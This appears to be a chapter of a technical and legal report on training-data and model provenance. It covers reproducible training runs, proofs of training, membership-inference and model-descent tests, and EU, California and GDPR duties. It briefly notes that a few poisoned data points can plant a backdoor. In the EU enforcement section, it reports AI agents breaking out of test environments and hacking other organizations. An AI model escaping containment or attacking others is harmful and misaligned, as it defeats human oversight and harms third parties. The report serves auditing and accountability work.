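Answers vary for the same reason. *DiFR* (2025), a study of how to verify a model's outputs, explains that the order of addition often depends on how many requests the server is handling at once. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), answers can differ between types of GPU even when the model always picks the most probable next word. The bank may therefore be unable to reproduce a disputed answer even if it logged everything about the request.

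#### What determinism costs

The solution is to always add the numbers in the same order. The computational overhead depends on whether results must match only on the same type of hardware or on every type.

*DASH* (2026) reports that, on the same hardware, the deterministic mode of a widely used program for *attention*, one of the main operations in a language model, can lower throughput by up to 37.9%. Its own scheduling method makes the backward pass, the slower half of that operation, up to 1.28 times faster. For checking a model's answers, *DiFR* notes that special software can already remove much of the variation on fixed hardware, so an auditor could rerun a request once and check for an exact match. Across different hardware, it predicts that auditors will still need statistical checks that tolerate small differences. The 2026 study of GPU types has since made one large part of the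 computation, the linear layers, identical to the last bit on three generations of Nvidia chips.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) made an entire training run reproducible across Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors by fixing the order of every sum, the order of the data and the random numbers. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can repeat any of the roughly 81,000 steps on a single machine and compare the result with a published hash.

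The run took about a month on 48 GPUs. It hashed the model's complete state at every step and was about 6.7 times slower than a well-optimized ordinary setup on the same machines. Without hashing, its software was 5.2 times slower on those machines and 6.8 times slower on a single machine with eight GPUs.

A matching replay is strong evidence that no hidden file was used, because it shows that the declared data and code turn the weights before a step into the weights after it. Even a model of this size can be an exception to Cesarano and Monperrus's claim that training runs can't be repeated exactly, if the developer plans for replay from the start. But replay can't show where the data came from, so every step would still match if a branch clerk had forged Ben's consent.

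#### How many steps to check

Repeating the whole run on one machine is impractical, so an auditor might check a random sample of steps. Checking 300 steps would have about a 95% chance of catching a developer who cheated in 1% of all steps, but only a 0.4% chance of catching one who cheated in a single step out of 81,000. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few data points can be enough to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers. They therefore want many volunteers to check individual steps, together covering the whole run.

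### Proofs of training

Most developers didn't train their models this way, and auditors can use looser checks for those models. In *proof-of-learning*, which researchers proposed in 2021, the developer saves checkpoints and the order of the data, and the auditor repeats the training between some of the checkpoints. The auditor accepts small differences in the results, because the hardware produces them even when the same training is repeated.

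*Proof-of-training-data* starts from a similar record and also tests the checkpoints against the data. A model usually predicts text better right after training on it. If the developer claims a batch came just before a checkpoint, but the checkpoint shows no such improvement on that batch, the claim is doubtful. Donaghy and colleagues object that both methods give only probable answers and could miss a small amount of secret data. Researchers have also shown that a dishonest developer could forge some early proofs of training.

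#### Proofs that keep the data secret

In all these methods, the auditor needs the training data and the weights, which the bank may be unwilling or unable to share. A *zero-knowledge proof* can convince the auditor that a computation is correct without revealing the private values behind it.

The developer first *commits* to the data and weights by publishing a short fingerprint of them. After that, the developer can't change them, but can reveal chosen values and prove that these values match the fingerprint. The developer must then prove that each calculation is correct. Most calculations in a neural network are long sums, and a method called *sumcheck* verifies these with little work for the auditor.

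For example, at the first step of training the lender's one-weight model, the gradients are −1 for Ana, 0 for Ben and −2 for Cho, and an empty fourth row adds 0. The lender claims that the total is −3. The formula g(a, b) = (1 − b)(−1 − a) gives the four values when a and b are each 0 or 1: g(0, 0) = −1, g(0, 1) = 0, g(1, 0) = −2 and g(1, 1) = 0.

1. The lender adds up g over both values of b and sends the result, −1 − a. The auditor checks that its values at a = 0 and a = 1 add up to −3.
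2. The auditor picks a random number, say a = 5, where the expression gives −6. The lender sends g(5, b) = −6 + 6b, and the auditor checks that its values at b = 0 and b = 1 add up to −6.
3. The auditor picks b = 3, where this expression gives 12. The lender uses the commitment to prove that g(5, 3) really is 12.

If the lender falsely claimed a total of −2, it would have to send a different expression in step 1. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false and true expressions almost certainly have different values at the auditor's random number. The lender then has to keep defending a false value until the last step, where it conflicts with the commitment. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms needs only 20. Real systems also disguise the messages so they reveal nothing about individual rows, and use lookup tables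 for functions that aren't sums or products.

#### How large a model they can cover

Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one is slow. The developer has to account for every intermediate value, using a kind of whole-number arithmetic that AI chips aren't built for. Xia and colleagues report that the program that produces the proof for one step of fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fits on one GPU only by processing one layer at a time.

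*VeriLoRA* (2025) was the first system to prove steps of *LoRA* fine-tuning, a common way to train an adapter. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also ties the proof to a declared dataset and rules for its use, so the proof fails if the developer swaps in an undeclared example or skips an update. The figures for these two systems in the table come from Xia and colleagues, and the others from Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, who compare their own system with earlier ones:

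| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | training of a logistic regression | about 1,000 weights | 10 minutes, plus about an hour for the commitment |
| Kaizen | one step of training an image network | 10.1 million weights | 15 minutes |
| *VeriLoRA* | one LoRA step | 13 billion weights, nearly all frozen | 2 to 4 minutes for 3 to 13 billion weights |
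| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | one LoRA step on declared data | not stated | 17 to 31 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | a finished model's score on test text | 13 billion weights | about 2 minutes for the main operations |

Proving a fine-tuning step with VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times longer than running the step itself. At four minutes per step, proving 1,000 steps would take almost three days. Proofs of training that changes every weight have only covered networks with up to tens of millions of weights, far fewer than a modern language model has.

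With such a proof for its own fine-tuning run, the bank could show that m1 came from m0 and the declared transcripts, with nothing added, without letting anyone outside the bank see a transcript. The proof would not show how the provider trained m0. These proof systems first round the weights to whole numbers or a fixed number of decimal places, so if the bank deploys the unrounded model, the proof applies to a slightly different model.

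Despite its name, *zkLLMPoT* proves a finished model's test score rather than how the developer trained it, which avoids the computation needed to prove each training step. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test text, and the developer proves the model's score on it. Choosing the text last prevents the developer from preparing the model for it. The method could show an auditor that the bank's assistant passes a safety test, but two models with completely different training data could get the same score. Liang and colleagues warn against reading the result as a guarantee of provenance.

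### Testing whether a model used a dataset

A publisher that suspects a developer trained on its articles often has no record to check and can only test the model. *Membership inference* relies on the fact that models tend to assign a higher probability to text they trained on. This test can mislead because some text is easy to predict even if the model never trained on it.

In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on real conversations between doctors and patients, then used a standard test to compare those with conversations that ChatGPT had written. The test rated the ChatGPT conversations as more likely to be training data, although the model had never seen them. Huang and colleagues think this is because machine-written text is simpler and therefore easier to predict.

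#### One document

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) set up a much fairer test in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the final 50-billion-token training stage of the open model OLMo 2 1B, inserting one document chosen at random from each of 7,814 pairs matched by subject and difficulty. The official run, which had the same data in every other position, showed what the model would have been like without the inserted documents.

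Even with this ideal comparison, the main test caught only 3.8% of documents the model had trained on once, at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of documents it had not trained on. A refined version caught 8.8%. Methods that used only the finished model did little better than chance. Detection improved with repetition, and the test caught most papers after the model had trained on them between four and eight times.

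Training on related documents can also raise a document's probability. Papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted became easier to predict too, because the model had trained on other papers of the same kind. This general improvement was larger than the extra effect of inserting a particular paper.

#### Many documents

Small effects add up over a collection. With 13 matched pairs, a test that wrongly flags 5% of innocent developers would detect the use of a collection 80% of the time. The owner needs similar documents that the developer definitely didn't use and, for comparison, a model trained in almost the same way. If the only model available for comparison is the published checkpoint from before the final stage, the test needs 87 pairs. The evidence survives further training, with 89% of the average effect remaining after the official fine-tuning.

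Owners can also put subtle marks in their text in advance and later test a model for them. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes a method for doing this. At an injection rate of 10%, the method detected 73.4% of cases in which a model with 7 billion weights had used the text, with 1% false positives. It doesn't help owners whose unmarked data is already in circulation.

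#### The August 2026 fine-tuning audit

Huang and colleagues designed a test for that situation. It needs no marks and no access to the model's probabilities, only its answers:

1. Give the model blank or very general prompts, so that it falls back on what it learned in fine-tuning. Use variations of its answers as new prompts, until there are about 2,000 answers.
2. Compare the answers with the owner's data, both in meaning and in which words are unusually common. This gives a score between 0 and 1.
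3. Recalculate the score on random resamples of both sets. Report use of the data only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above 0.5.

Tests of the audit used medical and legal data and three models with 2.8 to 8 billion weights. In some runs, a simulated developer reworded the data or passed its content through a second model to hide where it came from. On average over the range of thresholds that worked well, the audit detected 95.62% of the cases where the data had been used and wrongly flagged 4.38% of the cases where it had not.

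These rates may be too optimistic, because Huang and colleagues derived that range of thresholds from the same experiments and had only three pairs of datasets. The test also recognizes a source rather than particular records. It was positive even when the owner's comparison data shared no records with the training data, so it would probably also flag a developer who had lawfully licensed other conversations from the same website.

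#### Can these tests support an accusation?

*Subtle Injection* argues that its marks can. A marked dataset is 73 times as likely to give a positive result if the developer used it than if not, and forensic statisticians often call anything above 10 strong evidence. But how likely an accusation is to be true also depends on how common misuse was to begin with:

| Test | Use detected | False positives | Positives that are right if half of those tested are guilty | Positives that are right if 1 in 100 is guilty |
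|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document (Banaei and colleagues, main test) | 3.8% | 1% | 79% | 4% |
| One document (refined test) | 8.8% | 1% | 90% | 8% |
| Collection, 13 matched pairs | 80% | 5% | 94% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning audit (Huang and colleagues) | 95.6% | 4.4% | 96% | 18% |
| Planted marks (*Subtle Injection*) | 73.4% | 1% | 99% | 43% |

If an owner tests a hundred models and only one used the data, most accusations based on any of these tests will be false. The results are much more convincing when the owner already has good reason to suspect one developer.

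*On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) finds that existing membership tests respond mostly to surface features such as wording, which a developer can change by paraphrasing the data. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) argues that a positive score can't prove that a developer used a particular record, because a close copy can produce the same score. If a news site copied the bank's mortgage guide, a positive test can't show whether the developer used the bank's page or the news site's.

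The critics are right about single documents, where even an ideal comparison catches few cases. For whole collections, the evidence is good enough to justify demanding the developer's records, but I would not base a finding of guilt on it alone. Courts may not have to rely on it. *On the Evidentiary Limits* notes that a 2025 US court ruling on Anthropic's use of books relied entirely on documents and the company's own admissions.

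### Testing whether one model descends from another

Testing whether one model descends from another is easier, because a fine-tuned model stays very similar to its parent. But the auditor also has to know how often two unrelated models would look equally similar.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a way to test whether two models were trained independently. The units inside a layer of a neural network have no natural order, so unit 1 of one model has no reason to resemble unit 1 of a separately trained model. The auditor measures how similar the two models are, then shuffles the units of one model and measures again, say 99 times. If the models were trained independently, the original order has only a 1 in 100 chance of giving the highest similarity. If one model descends from the other, its units still line up with its parent's, so the original order gives a higher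 similarity than the shuffled ones. The auditor therefore knows the false-positive rate in advance, as long as the models' starting weights and training methods don't favor any particular order. The test detected a link to Llama 2 even in a model that had trained on another 750 billion tokens.

An auditor without access to the weights can test whether one model descends from another by comparing their answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) sends many random prompts to the suspected parent and the suspected child and counts how often their answers agree. Some agreement is coincidence, so it also counts how often the suspected child agrees with unrelated models. It reports descent only if the suspected parent agrees with the child significantly more often than any of the unrelated models do.

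Either test can expose a false entry for a base model, but a positive result doesn't always mean that one model came from the other. If two companies fine-tune m0 separately, their models are related even though neither company used the other's model.

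## What laws and audits require, and which provenance meets it

Few developers will sign their records or make their training runs repeatable unless they have to, and so far hardly anyone requires it. Most legal duties concern derivation, and developers can usually meet them by describing whole datasets. The main exception is deletion, since European data protection law may require a developer to show that a person's data is no longer in a model, and no test can fully establish that.

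### Which EU rules apply in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for *high-risk* systems and *general-purpose* models. High-risk systems include AI for credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so the lender's model would be high-risk if the lender operated in the EU. A general-purpose model, such as the base model m0 behind the bank's mortgage assistant, can do many different tasks.

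The rules for systems like the lender's were due to take effect in August 2026. The EU postponed them in July through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), mainly because the technical standards and national authorities that companies would rely on weren't ready. Together with the older dates in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the consolidated text, this gives the following timetable:

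| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Documentation and public training summary for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then) |
| Data governance, documentation and logging for high-risk uses such as credit | 2 December 2027 |
| The same for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Even then, a high-risk system already in service is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless a public authority is meant to use it. A private lender that deploys its model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never have to comply. An auditor needs the model's version history to check whether the exemption still holds, but an exempt lender has no duty under these rules to keep one.

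The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The best-known inquiry so far began after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organizations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents it as the Act's first test, but it doesn't concern training data. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that formal proceedings could open that month or in January, but the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the replies. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents, since it exempts research (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). It is therefore too early to tell how strictly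 the Commission will apply the rules on training data.

### What a lender will have to record

Article 10 of the amended EU AI Act requires the lender to have data practices that cover where its data came from, why it originally collected any personal data, and how it cleaned and labeled the data. A short description of each table and processing step would cover most of this.

The lender must also identify relevant gaps in the data, which is harder. When the lender lost Cho's consent form in the earlier example, the lineage of the score looked complete, because lineage contains only rows that the query used. To find such gaps, the lender has to record how many rows each step dropped and why. The data must also be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". Provenance can help find errors, but it can't show that there are none, since a traceable default may still be a clerk's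 typing mistake.

In the technical documentation described in *Annex IV*, the lender must name any pretrained system it built on, explain how it changed that system, and relate each version of its own system to earlier ones. Where relevant, the documentation must also include a general description of the training datasets and their "provenance", which has a much coarser meaning here than in database research. appliedAI Institute's *Data documentation* connects this requirement to *datasheets*, which are structured descriptions of datasets, usually written by hand.

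The lender must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes into service, according to Hogan Lovells' *Technical documentation obligations for AI providers*. Plain tables or PROV files are therefore safer than a format specific to one tool.

If the lender builds on another company's model, the two companies must agree in writing on what information the supplier will provide. The July amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

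#### Logs of the system in use

Under *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people notice risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, and not for a lender's system. Logs for biometric identification must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, any input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

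appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* connects Article 12 to dataset identifiers and run identifiers, with which a lender could trace unwanted behavior back to the training data. This is good practice but a generous reading of the Article. A lender could probably comply by logging each application's inputs, score and model version. The Act's minimum storage period for logs is only six months, though other laws may require longer.

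*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary system logs are not enough where people and AI share the work, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. At Earnest Operations, for example, an employee allegedly had to guess why a model had refused an applicant. If so, a log of inputs and scores would still look normal.

#### Explanations for the applicant

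*Article 86* entitles a refused applicant to an explanation of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision", but it doesn't mention training data. The EU didn't postpone this Article, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027, so it will probably have little effect before then.

"Main elements" could refer to contribution or to influence. In Glavic's loan example, a criminal record contributed nearly all of Peter's negative score but did not influence the outcome, because the bank would have refused the loan without it too. BEUC, the European consumer organization, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. Influence matters more for that purpose, because Peter could get the criminal record corrected and still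 not get the loan.

The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of existing data protection law in February 2025. A phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that sending the customer a complex formula would not be enough, but that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. For a simple score, a lender can calculate this by changing one input at a time, without the training data.

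### What developers of general-purpose models must publish

Article 53 requires three levels of disclosure. The Commission's AI Office can request technical documentation. Companies that build on the model, such as the bank, receive information about what the model can and can't do. The public receives a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model and its weights under a free license need only publish the summary, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

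The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what this summary must contain. It covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but the level of detail depends on the source:

| Source | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | their names |
| Scraped websites | the crawlers and dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
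| Licensed data | very little, because the rights holders already know |
| Other private datasets | their names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Text from other models | the names of models on the EU market, or a description of any others |

Small companies can list the top 5% of domains or the top 1,000. No developer has to identify individual works or the exact mix of sources, and each reports the total size by choosing one of three broad ranges. The required sections also don't cover documents that a model looks up while answering. The Commission's *General FAQ* promises rights holders "detailed descriptions of both public and private datasets", which is more than the template requires for private ones.

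Suppose a developer scraped 2 million domains and the summary lists 200,000 of them. A publisher whose site is listed knows that the developer used some of its pages, but not which. If its site isn't listed, the publisher learns almost nothing, because the site could be among the other 1.8 million, and copies of its articles could be on a listed site. The Commission recommends that developers answer such publishers' questions, but the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* points out that they don't have to. The AI Office won't check whether a developer used a particular work, but it can check whether the developer filled in the template correctly, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out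 a way for outsiders to assess the published summaries.

Some companies change a general-purpose model so much that they legally become the provider of a new one. Their summary covers only the data they added and names the model they started from. An auditor therefore has to follow the summaries back from model to model, much like the bank's recursive query, and has to stop at the first model that has no summary.

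#### California's disclosure law

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers who offer generative AI to the public in the state to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, and whether they include personal information or copyrighted works. It must also cover how the developer cleaned the data, when the developer collected it, and whether some of it is synthetic.

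The law also covers fine-tuning that materially changes a system. If the bank offered the mortgage assistant in California, it would probably have to describe its call transcripts, even though another company trained the base model. The law would not cover the lender's refusals, because credit scoring is not generative AI. As in the EU, the law requires a description of each dataset but does not require anyone to link an answer to its sources.

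### Deleting data, and deleting models

When Ben withdraws his consents, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally entitles him to have his data erased, unless the lender has another legal ground for keeping it. To erase it from tables and saved copies, the lender has to trace derivation at a finer level than the AI Act requires, finding Ben's own rows in every snapshot and anything a pipeline copied from them. Forward lineage then shows which models were trained on that data.

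European regulators have disagreed about what should happen to those models. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model's weights don't contain personal data, so a person can demand erasure from the training data or changes to the output, but not erasure from the model. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, decided that whether the weights contain personal data depends on the model. It considers a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about people in its training set, by any means someone is reasonably likely to use, is insignificant.

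The lender's one-weight model shows why the answer depends on what an attacker knows. The fully trained weight is Σxy / Σx². If Ben's outcome is y, the weight equals (1 + 2y + 2)/9, which is 1/3 if he defaulted and 5/9 if he repaid. Anyone who knows the other two borrowers' records and Ben's x can use the weight to work out whether Ben defaulted. With 100,000 borrowers, the attacker would need the records of the other 99,999, and the model would very probably pass the board's test.

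The test checks only whether the data can be extracted, so the lender's larger model could pass even if Ben's default still slightly lowered every applicant's score. Failing to extract the data is also weak evidence that nobody can, since even Banaei and colleagues' best test missed most documents that a model had trained on only once. Retraining without Ben's rows makes such a test unnecessary, and sharded training makes the retraining faster.

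The board says that if a developer trained on data unlawfully, regulators can order it to erase the dataset or the model, among other measures, provided the order is proportionate.

#### The Everalbum case

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete models. One of these companies, Everalbum, ran a photo storage app called Ever. In 2017, the company added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them. It later told users that it wouldn't apply face recognition unless they turned the feature on. According to the FTC's complaint, the feature was on by default, and until April 2019 most users couldn't turn it off.

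Everalbum also extracted millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with images from public datasets to create four new datasets for developing face recognition. It used technology developed with one of these datasets in the app and in a service it sold to businesses. The company had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but it kept them for years.

Everalbum settled in January 2021 and had to delete those photos, the numerical descriptions of the faces of users who hadn't given express consent, and every model or algorithm it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric data from the app's users. It also had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

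Under the phrase "in whole or in part", a company can't keep a model trained on a dataset of millions that included a single user's face, even if it can show that the face made no difference. To comply with such an order, the company therefore needs only provenance that links datasets to models. These links also protect the developer, because a company can keep a model if it can show that the model used only public images.

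The wording is less clear about models derived indirectly from the data. The bank's staff model was trained on practice questions from m2, which the bank had tuned with customer ratings. If a regulator ordered the bank to delete every model developed in part with the ratings, the bank could argue that it never used them to develop the staff model. The recursive query would still list that model, and the regulator or a court would have to decide whether the order covered it.

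### Matching each duty to a record

| Requirement | Question | Coarsest provenance that would do |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and preparation of data (Article 10) | derivation | a description of each dataset and step |
| Gaps in the data (Article 10) | derivation | counts of dropped rows, with reasons |
| Technical documentation (Annex IV) | derivation | a run record for each model version |
| Logs in use (Article 12) | derivation | inputs, output and model version for each request |
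| Explanation of a refusal (Article 86) | contribution or influence of the applicant's details | each detail's share of the score, or the score without it |
| Public summary (Article 53) | derivation | dataset names and the amount of content per domain |
| California's AB 2013 | derivation | a description of each dataset |
| Erasure of a person's records (GDPR) | derivation | forward lineage by row |
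| Erasure from a trained model (GDPR) | whether anyone can extract the data | none is enough, unless the developer retrains |
| FTC deletion order | derivation | links from datasets to models |
| Earnest's settlement | derivation | a yearly inventory, plus inputs and predictions |

Only erasure requires row-level lineage, and nothing in the table requires witnesses or polynomials, though they would still be useful. For example, the GDPR requires a lender that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate that consent was given. Ben's why-provenance shows which consent forms to produce and which training rows no longer have valid consent after a withdrawal, but the lender could also look this up in the consents table.

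None of these rules requires proof that a record is true. Annex IV requires dated and signed test reports, but an ordinary signature is enough. Otherwise the law relies on penalties for lying. Under the July amendment, the AI Office can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, order it to keep data and documents, and appoint outside auditors. These powers cover AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those in very large online platforms and search engines. The lender's system is in neither group, so national authorities would supervise it. Penalties discourage false entries only if someone might discover them, and to do that an auditor needs the hashes and attestations that the rules leave optional.

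### Objections to fuller disclosure

#### Trade secrets

Developers are increasingly reluctant to disclose their training data, according to Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model*. A rival who knew the exact mix of sources could copy years of experiments. In December 2025, the AI company xAI sued to block California's law, arguing in part that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

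Regulators can see information that the public can't, and confidentiality rules cover whatever they obtain under Article 53. In the Austrian case, the court held that a company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. This works well for a refused applicant. But the AI Office doesn't look for individual works, so the publisher of a particular article may have to sue to find out whether it has a case.

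A search service would help the publisher more. Gurioli and colleagues stress that their method for tracing code to its sources works only if the training data is accessible, but the developer could provide access without giving the public a copy. It could keep the index and tell the verified owner of a website which of its pages are in the data. With a sorted Merkle tree, it could also prove that a page is absent. Such a service reveals little about the overall mix of training data, so secrecy is a weak reason to refuse it.

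#### Privacy of the records

A provenance record that replaces Ben's row with its hash can still reveal his data if the row has few possible values. With 100,000 customers, eleven possible values of x and two outcomes, there are only 2.2 million possible rows. An employee with the customer list could hash them all in seconds and find the one that matches. The lender can prevent this by adding a long random number to each row before hashing it, and storing these numbers separately. If the lender then erases Ben's row and its random number, the hash can still be used to verify the log, but nobody can use it to test a guess about Ben.

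Deletion also limits what a later auditor can check. The July amendment lets developers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias, but they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first. They keep a record of why they needed the data. An auditor can read that record years later but can't repeat the bias test without the data.

#### Cost

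Vandendriessche and colleagues describe keeping software inventories up to date by hand as a significant barrier, and cite a survey in which only about half of the respondents were familiar with such inventories. Their training platform avoids this work by writing a signed inventory during each run. They suggest that developers could add a separate program to check finished runs against the AI Act or a company's own rules. Small and medium-sized companies will also be able to use a simplified form for the technical documentation.

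The strength of this objection depends on the kind of record. Logging every row's gradient can make training several times slower, so it would be unreasonable to require it of every lender. Run records add far less overhead and cover most of what the law requires.

A developer who kept no records while training an older model often can't reconstruct them. For general-purpose models released before August 2025, the Commission lets developers leave gaps in the summary if they state and justify them.
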